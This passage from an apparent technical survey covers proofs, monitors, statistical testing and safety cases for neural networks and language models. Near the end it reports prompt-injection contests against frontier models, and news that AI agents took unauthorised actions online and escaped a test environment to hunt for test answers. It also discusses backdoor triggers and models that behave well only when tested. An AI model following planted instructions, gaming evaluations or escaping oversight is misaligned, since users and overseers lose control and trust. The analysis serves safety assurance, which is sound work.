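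$$\forall x \in M \; \exists s \in S: \|x - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \forall s \in S: R_\varepsilon(s) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \forall x \in M \; \exists s \in S: \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(s)$$

With current models, the gap between the drawn image and the camera's is too large for the certified radii to cover. In Geng and colleagues' four tasks, the average squared error per pixel was between 0.0008 and 0.0080, which corresponds to typical Euclidean distances of 2.7 to 8.6 for images of 96 by 96 pixels. The Lipschitz networks described earlier had certified radii of about 0.1 to 0.3 on most test images, and those images were smaller.

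Unreal inputs in $S$ are a smaller problem. Like static in a whole-domain proof, they can cause false alarms but do not weaken a proof that succeeds. Replacing the whole domain with a smaller set reduces false alarms but risks leaving out real inputs.

The description may also share errors with the network under test. Serrano and colleagues trained the decoder and the distance estimator on the same images, so neither learned from situations missing from those images. Mislabelled data can also cause shared errors. If the dataset labels some 1s as 7s, the generator for 7 will draw some 1s, a classifier trained on the same labels will classify them as 7s, and these answers will be counted as correct in the proof.

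Geng and colleagues train the decoder so that the controller responds to an image from the decoder as it would to one from the camera. For the car on the hill, this reduced the average difference between real and simulated paths from about 3% of the range to 0.07%. But when they gave this goal too much weight, the images became inaccurate even though the controller's responses stayed close. They say the decoder then fits the controller rather than the camera. A developer who retrains the controller would have to check the decoder again.

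### How far evidence can close the gap

Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much their results depend on the generator. They split a larger collection of digits into two halves, each with about 17,000 images per digit, and trained a generator on each half. The two generators gave almost the same results for every classifier tested, which is good evidence that the choice of individual training images hardly matters. The test provides only weak evidence about missing inputs, because a writing style absent from the collection would be absent from both generators. When the two generators were trained on different kinds of digits, the scores of ordinary classifiers differed by about six points.

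Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply these networks. This would make shared errors less likely and stop a developer from adjusting the description to suit the product. An outside body could still overlook the same rare situations.

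In Geng and colleagues' study, the certificates apply only to the loop with the learned camera. An early version used a statistical method to bound how far the real path could stray from the simulated one, but a later revision leaves this step to future work. In three of the four tasks, the "real" system was itself a standard computer simulation.

In September 2026, Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, examined what samples can establish about the set they come from. The manifold hypothesis holds that data such as images of digits lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Choi's method measures the mismatch between a proposed surface $S$ and the true set $M$ by the Hausdorff distance:

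$$d_H(M, S) = \max\Big\{ \sup_{x \in M} \mathrm{dist}(x, S), \; \sup_{s \in S} \mathrm{dist}(s, M) \Big\}$$

The first term is the distance from $S$ to the real input farthest from it, and the second is the distance from $M$ to the member of $S$ farthest from it. A certificate over a set $S$ with a small $d_H$ would therefore leave no real input far from $S$ and include no input far from $M$.

Choi proves that such certificates are possible with a chosen level of confidence, but only under an assumption that no one can confirm from the samples. A ball of radius $t$ around any point of $M$ must have a probability of at least $c\,t^s$, so that no part of $M$ is too rare. The number of samples needed grows quickly with $s$. If $s = 10$ and $c = 1$, a distance of 0.2 with 95% confidence requires about 330 billion samples, even without measurement noise.

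A simple example shows why the assumption is necessary. Suppose the true set is either a circle of radius 1 or the same circle with a short straight branch of length $\ell$, and that samples fall evenly along its length. The probability that all $N$ samples miss the branch is

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{2\pi + \ell}\right)^N$$

For $\ell = 0.0001$ and $N = 10{,}000$, this is 85%. No analysis of those samples could then reveal the branch, however precisely each point was measured. If the branch represents a rare kind of road accident, it may be the most important part of the set.

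Without the assumption, Choi can still bound how often inputs fall far from $S$. If none of 10,000 new, randomly drawn and accurately measured inputs lies further from $S$ than a given distance, then with 95% confidence at most about 1.4% of all inputs lie beyond that distance. Those inputs could still be the dangerous ones, because the bound covers only how common they are. Choi's experiments certify geometric shapes such as a torus and use images only for comparison, so nobody has yet obtained such a certificate for photographs.

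### Operating conditions

Engineers can also restrict a system's use to conditions that the description covers. The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. Outside these conditions, the system has to refuse to start, hand over to the driver or stop safely.

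This domain describes the world and not the pixels, so a proof about images supports a claim about the vehicle only through three steps:

1. The vehicle is within its operational design domain.
2. Whenever that is so, the camera's image belongs to $S$.
3. Every image in $S$ has the required property.

A verifier can establish only the last step. The coverage claim, which is the step from road conditions to images, needs evidence from the real world. Narrow conditions make that evidence easier to collect. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray image it takes in a year. If its patients and machines change little from year to year, these images can serve as a random sample of the images the network will receive there, but not at another hospital.

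A clock, a map and a speed sensor can check many of the operating conditions. A program whose only input is a speed is easy to verify for every possible speed. But these devices do not use the image, so they will not detect mud on the lens or a pattern stuck to a road sign.

### The monitor at the gate

A runtime monitor can check the image itself and pass it to the network only if it belongs to $S$. Suppose a proof covers every member of $S$, and the monitor never accepts anything else. Together they give

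$$\forall x \in X: \; \mathrm{accept}(x) \Rightarrow x \in S \quad \text{and} \quad \forall x \in S: Q(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \forall x \in X: \; \mathrm{accept}(x) \Rightarrow Q(x)$$

The combined system therefore has a guarantee over the whole input domain. If $S$ omits a real input, the system now rejects it instead of returning an unprotected answer, so the operator at least learns that the guarantee over $S$ did not apply.

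The monitor must also work over the whole input domain, because it receives whatever the camera or an attacker delivers. The developer excluded static from the proof about the classifier, but now has to show that the monitor handles static correctly. If the monitor is a neural network that works well only on familiar inputs, it may need its own monitor, and so on.

This regress ends if some gate is simple enough to verify on every input. The gate's task is easier than the classifier's because it does not have to label static as a digit and can reject too much without breaking the guarantee. For example, the corners of ordinary MNIST scans are black, so a developer could define $S$ as all images whose four corner pixels are at most 0.1. A program of a few lines can check this for any of the $10^{1888}$ possible images. This gate would stop anyone from exploiting the flawed classifier by brightening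 the top-left pixel, even if the developer did not know about the flaw. But this $S$ still contains almost every image of static with dark corners, so a proof over it would be nearly as hard as one over the whole domain.

The more selective descriptions also allow gates that are exact apart from the usual rounding errors. For a flow model, the gate runs the model backwards and compares $\|z\|_1$ with $r(q)$. For a generator, the gate can search for a list $z$ that produces the image to within a tolerance that the proof covers. It confirms any $z$ it finds by running the generator once, so the guarantee does not depend on how the search works. If the search misses a suitable $z$, the gate only rejects an image it could have accepted.

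Xie and colleagues' property requires $Q$ to hold for every pixel array on which their autoencoder's error is small. Once this is proved, the same autoencoder can screen images in use without a separate proof of its accuracy. Every image it accepts has the property $Q$, even if it wrongly accepts some static. Its mistakes do not make the proof false, though they make the proof harder or the system less useful.

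All these gates check inputs against a mathematical description, but they can't check that an image means what its users think it means. The boxes around sentences described earlier have the same limitation, because a program can tell exactly whether an embedding lies in a box but not whether the sentence belongs there. No formal set defines "all daylight road scenes", so a monitor that has to accept them must rely on learned judgement, which can fail as the earlier detectors of unfamiliar images did.

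An operator of a language model could accept only prompts whose perplexity under a small reference model is below a set threshold. A program can check this condition exactly for any token sequence. The filter would block most triggers made of random tokens, but also many harmless questions about damaged files or unusual code. A guarantee about the accepted prompts would still require a proof about the language model itself, and current verifiers cannot handle models that large.

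## Guarantees over a probability distribution of inputs

Operators can often collect meaningful inputs even when they cannot describe them, by saving what a camera records or what users type. Such samples support claims about how often a network fails. Meaningless inputs such as static count toward the failure rate only as often as they occur. If one camera frame in a million is static, static can add at most one in a million to the failure rate.

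### Probabilistic robustness

The definition that Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2019 draws two inputs from the distribution $P$ and compares the network's outputs on them. With $k$ for the permitted steepness, it reads:

$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim P}\Big[\|D(x') - D(x)\| \le k \, \|x' - x\| \;\Big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The long vertical bar means "given that", so the probability is taken only over pairs of nearby inputs. The condition inside is the Lipschitz condition from earlier, but a share $\delta$ of these pairs may violate it.

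Mangal and colleagues argue that even local robustness is too strict when nobody is attacking the system. A model fails the test if a single altered version of a photograph changes its answer, even if no camera would ever produce that version.

The one-pixel classifier shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we ask only whether the class stays the same. Among all pairs of values at most 0.1 apart, about 5% lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but 20% of single values are within 0.1 of a value on the other side. If the pixels in real scans are always below 0.3 or above 0.7, both figures drop to zero without any change to the classifier.

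Drawing two inputs independently works poorly for photographs. Two independent photographs almost never agree to within 0.1 at every pixel, and the few pairs that do may be near-duplicates, such as two black frames. The probability is therefore a poor measure of robustness to small changes in a typical picture. Mangal and colleagues outlined an algorithm for checking their definition but had not finished implementing it.

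*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* avoids this problem by drawing one input and then altering it at random. An input fails if more than a share $t$ of its altered versions change class, and at most a share $\rho$ of inputs may fail:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\Big[\Pr_{x'}\big[\mathrm{class}(x') \ne \mathrm{class}(x)\big] > t\Big] \le \rho$$

$x'$ is a random point within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Setting $t$ to zero gives a worst-case guarantee around each input, as in Fijalkow and Gupta's definition.

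The experiment used a program that draws 50 kinds of human-like handwritten characters, and a classifier that ranked among the best on such characters. About 95% of the characters passed with $t = 10^{-5}$, 86% with $10^{-10}$ and 73.5% with $10^{-15}$. So for roughly a fifth of the characters, the classifier treats some altered versions differently, but these versions are too rare to find reliably with 100,000 random alterations. Random sensor noise would hardly ever produce them, but an attacker can use the network's gradients to search for them even if they are rare.

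A share of $10^{-15}$ is too small to measure by counting, so the researchers used multilevel splitting. This method generates altered versions of a character, keeps the tenth that come closest to changing class, generates new versions that are at least as close, and repeats. Each round accounts for a factor of ten, so fifteen rounds reach $10^{-15}$. In the most accurate run, they did this for 60 of 800 characters and predicted the results for the others from the average and spread of their margins. The percentages are therefore estimates. Even if every character had been judged correctly, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one behind such certificates, would place the true share only within about five percentage points. Getting within one point would take about 18,000 characters.

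Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that no finite number of samples can verify that an input's share of bad neighbours is below $t$. Sampling can only establish this with some level of confidence, which adds another parameter and turns the guarantee into a probability of a probability of a probability. They are right that this is hard to interpret, but any claim based on samples needs a confidence level.

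### Failures per demand

Robustness is only one thing an operator might count. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, start from the operational profile, a term from software engineering for the probability of each input in actual use. With $P$ as the profile and $c(x)$ as the true class, the probability of failure on demand is

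$$\mathrm{pfd} = \sum_{x \in X} P(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{class}(x) \ne c(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses this measure. It sums over the whole input domain, but an input that never occurs contributes nothing.

Bensalem and colleagues contrast a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe and keep it there, with a "probabilistic" view, in which engineers measure how often it fails. They prefer the probabilistic view for systems with learned components because failures of neural networks are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect network. They therefore aim for a statistical guarantee that the error rate is below a given limit, with a given confidence, and concede that this is weaker than a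 proof that no failures exist.

The measure depends on someone deciding what counts as a failure. A scan that one person reads as a 1 and another as a 7 has no agreed $c(x)$, and neither does static. For static, the operator can count any answer other than a rejection as a failure. The measure also treats all failures alike, so a developer who cares mainly about dangerous failures, which are usually much rarer, has to count them separately.

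### What clean tests establish

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can exclude, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest remaining rate is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

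Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate, and a limit of $10^{-9}$ takes about three billion tests. At one test per second, that is 95 years. A data centre that runs a thousand tests per second needs 35 days, but a person or program also has to judge three billion answers. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, which is the main advantage of testing over the proofs described earlier.

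Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the same arithmetic into a threshold for what a set of tests can show. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its failures. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security vendor with a commercial interest in such testing, but anyone can check the formula by hand. It compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is $p$, and that it is only $rp$, where $r$ might be one half. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

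$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

To push this factor down to some target $\tau$ with at most $N$ tests, the rate in question must be at least

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 tests and $r = \tau = 0.5$, the threshold failure rate is $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. For any failure rate $p$ below this, 100,000 tests without a failure reduce the odds that the rate is $p$ rather than $p/2$ by less than half.

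| Failure rate in question | Clean tests to exclude it with 95% confidence | Clean tests to halve its odds against half that rate | Clean tests to cut those odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to detect failures that occur once in a hundred prompts. If the feared failure rate is 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at that rate, so finding only one is evidence of improvement.

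These figures assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template produces 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

For a language model, it also matters whether failures are counted per prompt or per reply, because both the choice of prompt and the sampling of tokens are random. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, in which testers drew five replies to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This supports a rate per prompt of between 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive single replies, and the rate per reply can't be calculated from the published figures.

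### Estimating rare outputs without seeing them

Three billion tests are too many for most developers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from far fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) states the problem for prompts drawn at random from a distribution $P$. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when that property is too rare to appear in a sample.

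One family of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution $P'$ that favours the rare output and corrects for the change. With $A(x) = 1$ if prompt $x$ produces the output and 0 otherwise,

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[A(x) = 1\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}\left[\frac{P(x)}{P'(x)} \, A(x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. If $P'$ makes every triggering prompt ten million times likelier, an output with a probability of one in a billion appears in 1% of the samples. Each appearance then counts for only one ten-millionth. Wu and Hilton built one version on a known method for finding jailbreaks, and they point out that any search for failures can serve in this way if someone can calculate the ratio $P/P'$.

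Importance sampling still requires finding prompts that trigger the output, which is sometimes infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, even though the probability of that code is about $2^{-256}$. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal states. They split each state into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs gave about four billion artificial states. They counted how many would produce the target output. This method works only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

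They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a random prompt would make a given token the most likely next one. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method was allowed 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best and extrapolation second, and both beat ordinary sampling. The prompts were tokens drawn independently from lists such as English words or hexadecimal digits, so most of them were nonsense.

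Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that comparison. The scoring rule Wu and Hilton used was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a rule that accepts zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They also added a method that applies multilevel splitting to internal states.

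Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The ranking of the other methods depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. When the penalties were about equal, the new method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, extrapolation performed best because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophes may prefer overestimates, but an estimate that is usually too high is not an upper bound.

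The errors were large, with a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the method and setting. The reference values were also uncertain, because an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic, not a certification. The four-layer model is also tiny by current standards, and producing a single token is a much simpler event than producing a harmful plan.

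### Bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give bounds that are proven and that apply to larger models. Each bound holds for one fixed prompt, and the probability is only over the sampling of the reply. The bounds do not carry over to any other prompt, even one that differs by a comma.

All possible replies to one prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. The algorithm explores branches that seem likely to turn harmful based on the model's internal states. When a separate checker labels an unfinished reply harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total. Finding more harmful replies could only increase the total, so it is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, even when a poor choice of branches makes it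 small.

In one experiment, researchers asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for the ingredients of an explosive. A program counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and the standard amount of randomness, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. The tree search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$. A slightly stricter form of the rule of three, applied to the ordinary samples, gave an upper bound of 5.2% with 95% confidence, about five orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

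A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe, but arguing that it is safe requires an upper bound. In principle, a developer could get one from the tree by subtracting the total probability of all replies known to be harmless from 1. But each long reply has a tiny probability, so the search would have to list almost all of them. The developer would therefore still need billions of samples for an upper bound of $10^{-9}$ on one prompt.

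*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also fixes the prompt. The method steers the model's internal states to create an unsafe version, draws replies from it, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would produce something harmful. This takes far fewer samples than drawing from the original model until it fails, but it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the method from one prompt to a distribution of prompts for future work.

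### When use differs from testing

All these results hold for the distribution that the tester sampled. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and suppose that no input is more than $M$ times as likely in use as it was in testing. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{use}}[F] = \sum_{x \in F} P_{\text{use}}(x) \;\le\; M \sum_{x \in F} P_{\text{test}}(x) = M \cdot \Pr_{\text{test}}[F]$$

After $n$ clean tests, the limit on the failure rate in use is therefore about $3M/n$. Suppose a carmaker tests where 2% of the images show rain and sells the car where 20% do, with nothing else changed. Then $M$ is 10, and three million clean tests support a limit of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million.

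$M$ is rarely that small, because differences in the likelihood of each token or pixel multiply across the input. If each of 100 tokens can be 1.1 times as likely in use as in testing, independently of the others, the whole prompt can be about 14,000 times as likely. With the same ratio for each of 784 pixels, an image can be roughly $10^{32}$ times as likely. The real failure rate may hardly change between testing and use, but the formula can't show this when $M$ is so large.

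If testing left out some input altogether, $M$ is infinite. Kaur gives the example of a system that fails only in one region, which the tests almost never reach but which makes up nearly all of actual use. Passing the tests then puts no limit on the failure rate in actual use. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts from the same collection were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference is expected because the collections are meant to imitate attackers, but nobody has published a large enough sample of real attacks to show whether they imitate them well.

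Another useful assumption is that most inputs in use follow the test distribution, while the remaining share $\beta$ can be anything. The failure rate is then at most the upper limit established by testing plus $\beta$. For example, an operator who knows that damaged files make up one upload in a million can add one in a million to the limit, whatever those files contain.

Neither formula helps against someone who can choose the input. Suppose an attacker knows one failing input $x^*$ and always submits it. Its probability in use is 1, so $M$ is at least $1/P_{\text{test}}(x^*)$, and the limit becomes

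$$M \cdot \Pr_{\text{test}}[F] \;\ge\; \frac{\Pr_{\text{test}}[F]}{P_{\text{test}}(x^*)} \;\ge\; 1$$

The last step holds because $x^*$ is itself a member of $F$. The bound is vacuous however rarely the system failed in testing.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this for models that behave well only when they detect signs of being tested. A tester could choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on it. $M$ would then be finite. But if the distribution gives equal weight to all $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, $M$ can be as large as $10^{511}$, and the estimated failure rate would have to be below $10^{-511}$ to rule anything out. A single failing sequence has that probability, so the only failure rate low enough is zero, which is a whole-domain guarantee. Such an estimate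 cannot establish this, because it cannot distinguish zero from one failure in $10^{511}$.

### Sampling the attackers

Defenders of testing can reply that attackers have to search for failing inputs, and that testers can run the same searches. If each trial is a complete attack with a random starting point, the rule of three applies to attacks instead of prompts. After 3,000 independent attacks without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that another attack of the same kind has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

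Searching for attacks improves on testing with ordinary prompts, and it needs no description of which inputs are meaningful, since a search can end in fluent English or in gibberish. A well-chosen attack also provides far more information per trial. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. If the attack worked equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence about whether the model is safe. To find out how well the attack works, the tester has to try it on a model known to be unsafe.

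Each trial then takes more work. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has carried out only one trial. If thirty campaigns by human experts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 10%. Automated attacks are easier to repeat, but real attackers can repeat them too. If each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of success, someone who runs a million of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

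The larger difficulty is that the argument about $M$ now applies to methods of attack. The tests could not have sampled a method that nobody had invented yet, and attackers have a strong reason to look for one once the known methods stop working. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. Where the same people attack in much the same way from month to month, as some fraudsters do, a bank can sample last month's attempts to forecast the next month's reasonably well. Such a forecast is much less credible for a new model that draws skilled attackers who study its defences. The owner of a backdoor does not search, because the key already gives a failing input.

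## What each kind of guarantee can support in a safety case

A company that wants to deploy a system has to argue about the harm it could cause. A robustness proof or a failure rate is only one part of that argument, and the company has to explain in its safety case how the proof or rate relates to that harm.

### From a top claim to the evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how engineers in older industries manage risk. They list the events that can cause harm and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the others. A named owner must accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, or spend more money to reduce it. In Britain, the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

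The safety case sets out this reasoning as a tree. The top claim is about the whole system, and an argument splits it into narrower claims until a test result, a proof or a record can support each one. In the example for a frontier model, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

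*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises an earlier template for frontier AI because it attached evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Robustness proofs invite the same mistake. Suppose a bank uses the digit classifier $D$ to read handwritten amounts on cheques. Its safety case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** automatic reading costs the bank and its customers less than 100,000 euros a year.
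  - Misreadings of ordinary cheques are rare. The evidence is an error rate on a random sample of last month's cheques.
  - Nobody can change a reading with marks too faint for a person to see. The evidence is a proof of global robustness, together with the share of real digits whose margins exceed its threshold.
  - No single misreading costs more than 1,000 euros. The evidence is a limit in the payment software.
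- **Assumptions:** the bank runs the same network that the verifier analysed, next year's cheques resemble last month's, and nobody can alter the file between the scanner and the network.

The robustness proof supports only one of the three branches, and it depends on an assumption about the scanner that no verifier can check. A fraudster who can edit the file doesn't need faint marks, because he can replace the whole amount.

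Let $p$ be the highest probability of harm that the evidence allows if all the assumptions hold, and let $q$ be the probability that at least one of them is false. Then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le p + q$$

If the bank is 99% sure of its assumptions, the right-hand side is about 1% whether $p$ is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-25}$. Beyond a certain point, a tighter proof adds almost nothing to the case, and it is better to work on the assumptions. The notation in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lets a writer attach a statement of confidence to a claim, which is a natural place to record $q$.

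*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also argues that frontier safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of its engineers' design decisions, not because test aircraft haven't crashed. This is a reason to prefer limits that a developer builds into a system. But the paper questions whether formal methods can handle general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for modest software.

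### Claims and the inputs they have to cover

| Safety claim | Inputs it has to cover | Guarantee that fits | Assumption left over | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use rarely goes wrong | Most inputs, weighted by how often they occur | Distribution-relative | Future inputs resemble the tested ones, and the testers judged the answers correctly | A change in who uses the system, or for what |
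| The system is correct under stated conditions | Every input those conditions can produce | Domain-relative | The description includes every such input | A real input that the description omits |
| Nobody can misuse the system | Every input an attacker can submit | An output limit for every prompt, if someone can list the forbidden outputs | The list is complete | A harmful output missing from the list |
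| The system has no hidden trigger | Every input, combined with every possible trigger | Whole-domain | The trigger is a change of the kind the proof covers, and the deployed network is the one analysed | A different kind of change, such as a white patch |
| The system stays within its task | Every input | An output limit for every prompt | Every output passes through the checking program, and every permitted output is acceptable | A route around the program, or a permitted output that does harm |

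A claim that a system stays within its task is much easier to establish than a claim about misuse, although both cover the same inputs. For the task claim, the developer needs only a short list of what the system may do. A misuse claim requires a list of everything the system must not do, and nobody has managed to write one for harmful text. Without that list, a developer can only report the success rate of known attacks, which supports a weaker claim.

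Each row needs its own evidence. For example, a low failure rate in ordinary use does not support the claim about hidden triggers, and a proof of stability does not support the claim about ordinary use.

### A medical question-answering service

Suppose a hospital lets patients use its website to ask about their medicines. A language model chooses one of 2,000 passages that pharmacists have approved, or declines and gives a telephone number. A program uses constrained decoding to prevent any other output. The hospital expects 50,000 questions a year.

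The worst hazard is that the model invents a dose or explains how to take a fatal one. The program eliminates this hazard for every prompt, as long as the pharmacists approve only sound passages and keep them up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for this kind of design decision.

The other hazard is a sound passage that does not fit the question, such as an adult dose in reply to a question about a child. No output limit can prevent this, so the hospital needs to estimate the error rate. Pharmacists could judge the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions from a trial period. If none is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000, or 50 dangerous answers a year. If most patients noticed the mismatch or checked the packet, so that only one in a hundred of those answers led to serious harm, the hospital should expect at most one such case every two years.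 Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what patients would do without the service. Lowering the upper bound tenfold would require 30,000 judged answers, which is expensive but possible.

An average error rate is enough here because the output limit has removed most reasons to attack. A clever prompt can retrieve only passages that the hospital is willing to show anyone, and a badly chosen passage misleads only the person who asked. One exception is a link that opens the page with a question already filled in, which an attacker could send to other people, but the hospital can choose not to offer such links. The remaining concern is ordinary changes in what people ask, such as those caused by a new drug or a flu season. If no type of question becomes more than three times as common as in the trial, the limit on the error rate rises to three in 1,000.

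The safety case would be weaker if the model wrote its own answers, because a domain certificate limits off-topic replies but not wrong medical advice, which would then be the main hazard. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) gives the example of a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation, even though the drug label it retrieved contradicts its claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug. Koomullil proposes a gate that also counts the evidence against each claim and blocks the answer if the contradictions carry too much weight.

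Koomullil uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that the gate's calculation is correct, but a language model still decides whether a passage contradicts a claim. In a test on general-knowledge questions with planted contradictions, the gate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Nobody has yet repeated the test on clinical text. A hospital could cite the proof to rule out errors in the calculation, but it would need a separate error rate for the model's judgement.

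### An agent that reads the open web

Suppose a company sells an agent that can browse any website, read its user's files, send email and pay bills. The main claim of a safety case would be that the agent takes no seriously harmful action, whatever pages it reads. Anyone can publish a page, so the claim has to cover pages that attackers write.

No available guarantee can show that an agent will never take a harmful action, whatever web page it reads. Current verifiers cannot analyse a model as large as the agent's, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful action for them to use. Limiting the claim to pages that fit a description of acceptable input would not help, because a page that tells the agent to forward the user's files can be in fluent English and look like any other. A monitor for such pages would need its own guarantee, and a failure rate measured on last month's pages does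 not guarantee the same rate on new ones.

Tests confirm that the hazard is real. *Latest News* (March 2026), from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 frontier models would read. Each model was compromised at least once. Agents can also do harm without an attacker. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

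The company can still prove narrower claims by limiting what the agent is able to do.

| Claim about the agent | Can it hold for every page? |
|---|---|
| It never spends more than 500 euros a day | Yes, if the payment software enforces the limit |
| It never deletes the backups | Yes, if it has no access to them |
| It never reveals the user's private files | Only if it cannot both read them and send anything out |
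| It never helps a fraudster deceive the user | Not with any current method |

The payment limit caps the loss even if an attack succeeds. If the user checks the account once a month, the loss before anyone notices is at most 15,500 euros. The claim about private files is harder to support because the web addresses an agent requests can carry information. An agent that can open any address can leak whatever it can read, even with its email switched off. To support the claim, the company would have to remove the agent's access to either the private files or the open web.

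More detailed rules for actions help only as far as someone has thought of the right ones. Koomullil tested a gate that lets an agent change files only if a proof checker confirms that the action meets written conditions. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the experiment, short of the 95% target set in advance, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of banned commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The checker correctly confirmed that the remaining third met the written conditions, but those conditions did not rule out everything unsafe. Adding the missing conditions identified from the gate's log would stop the same actions next time, but not necessarily others.

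### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

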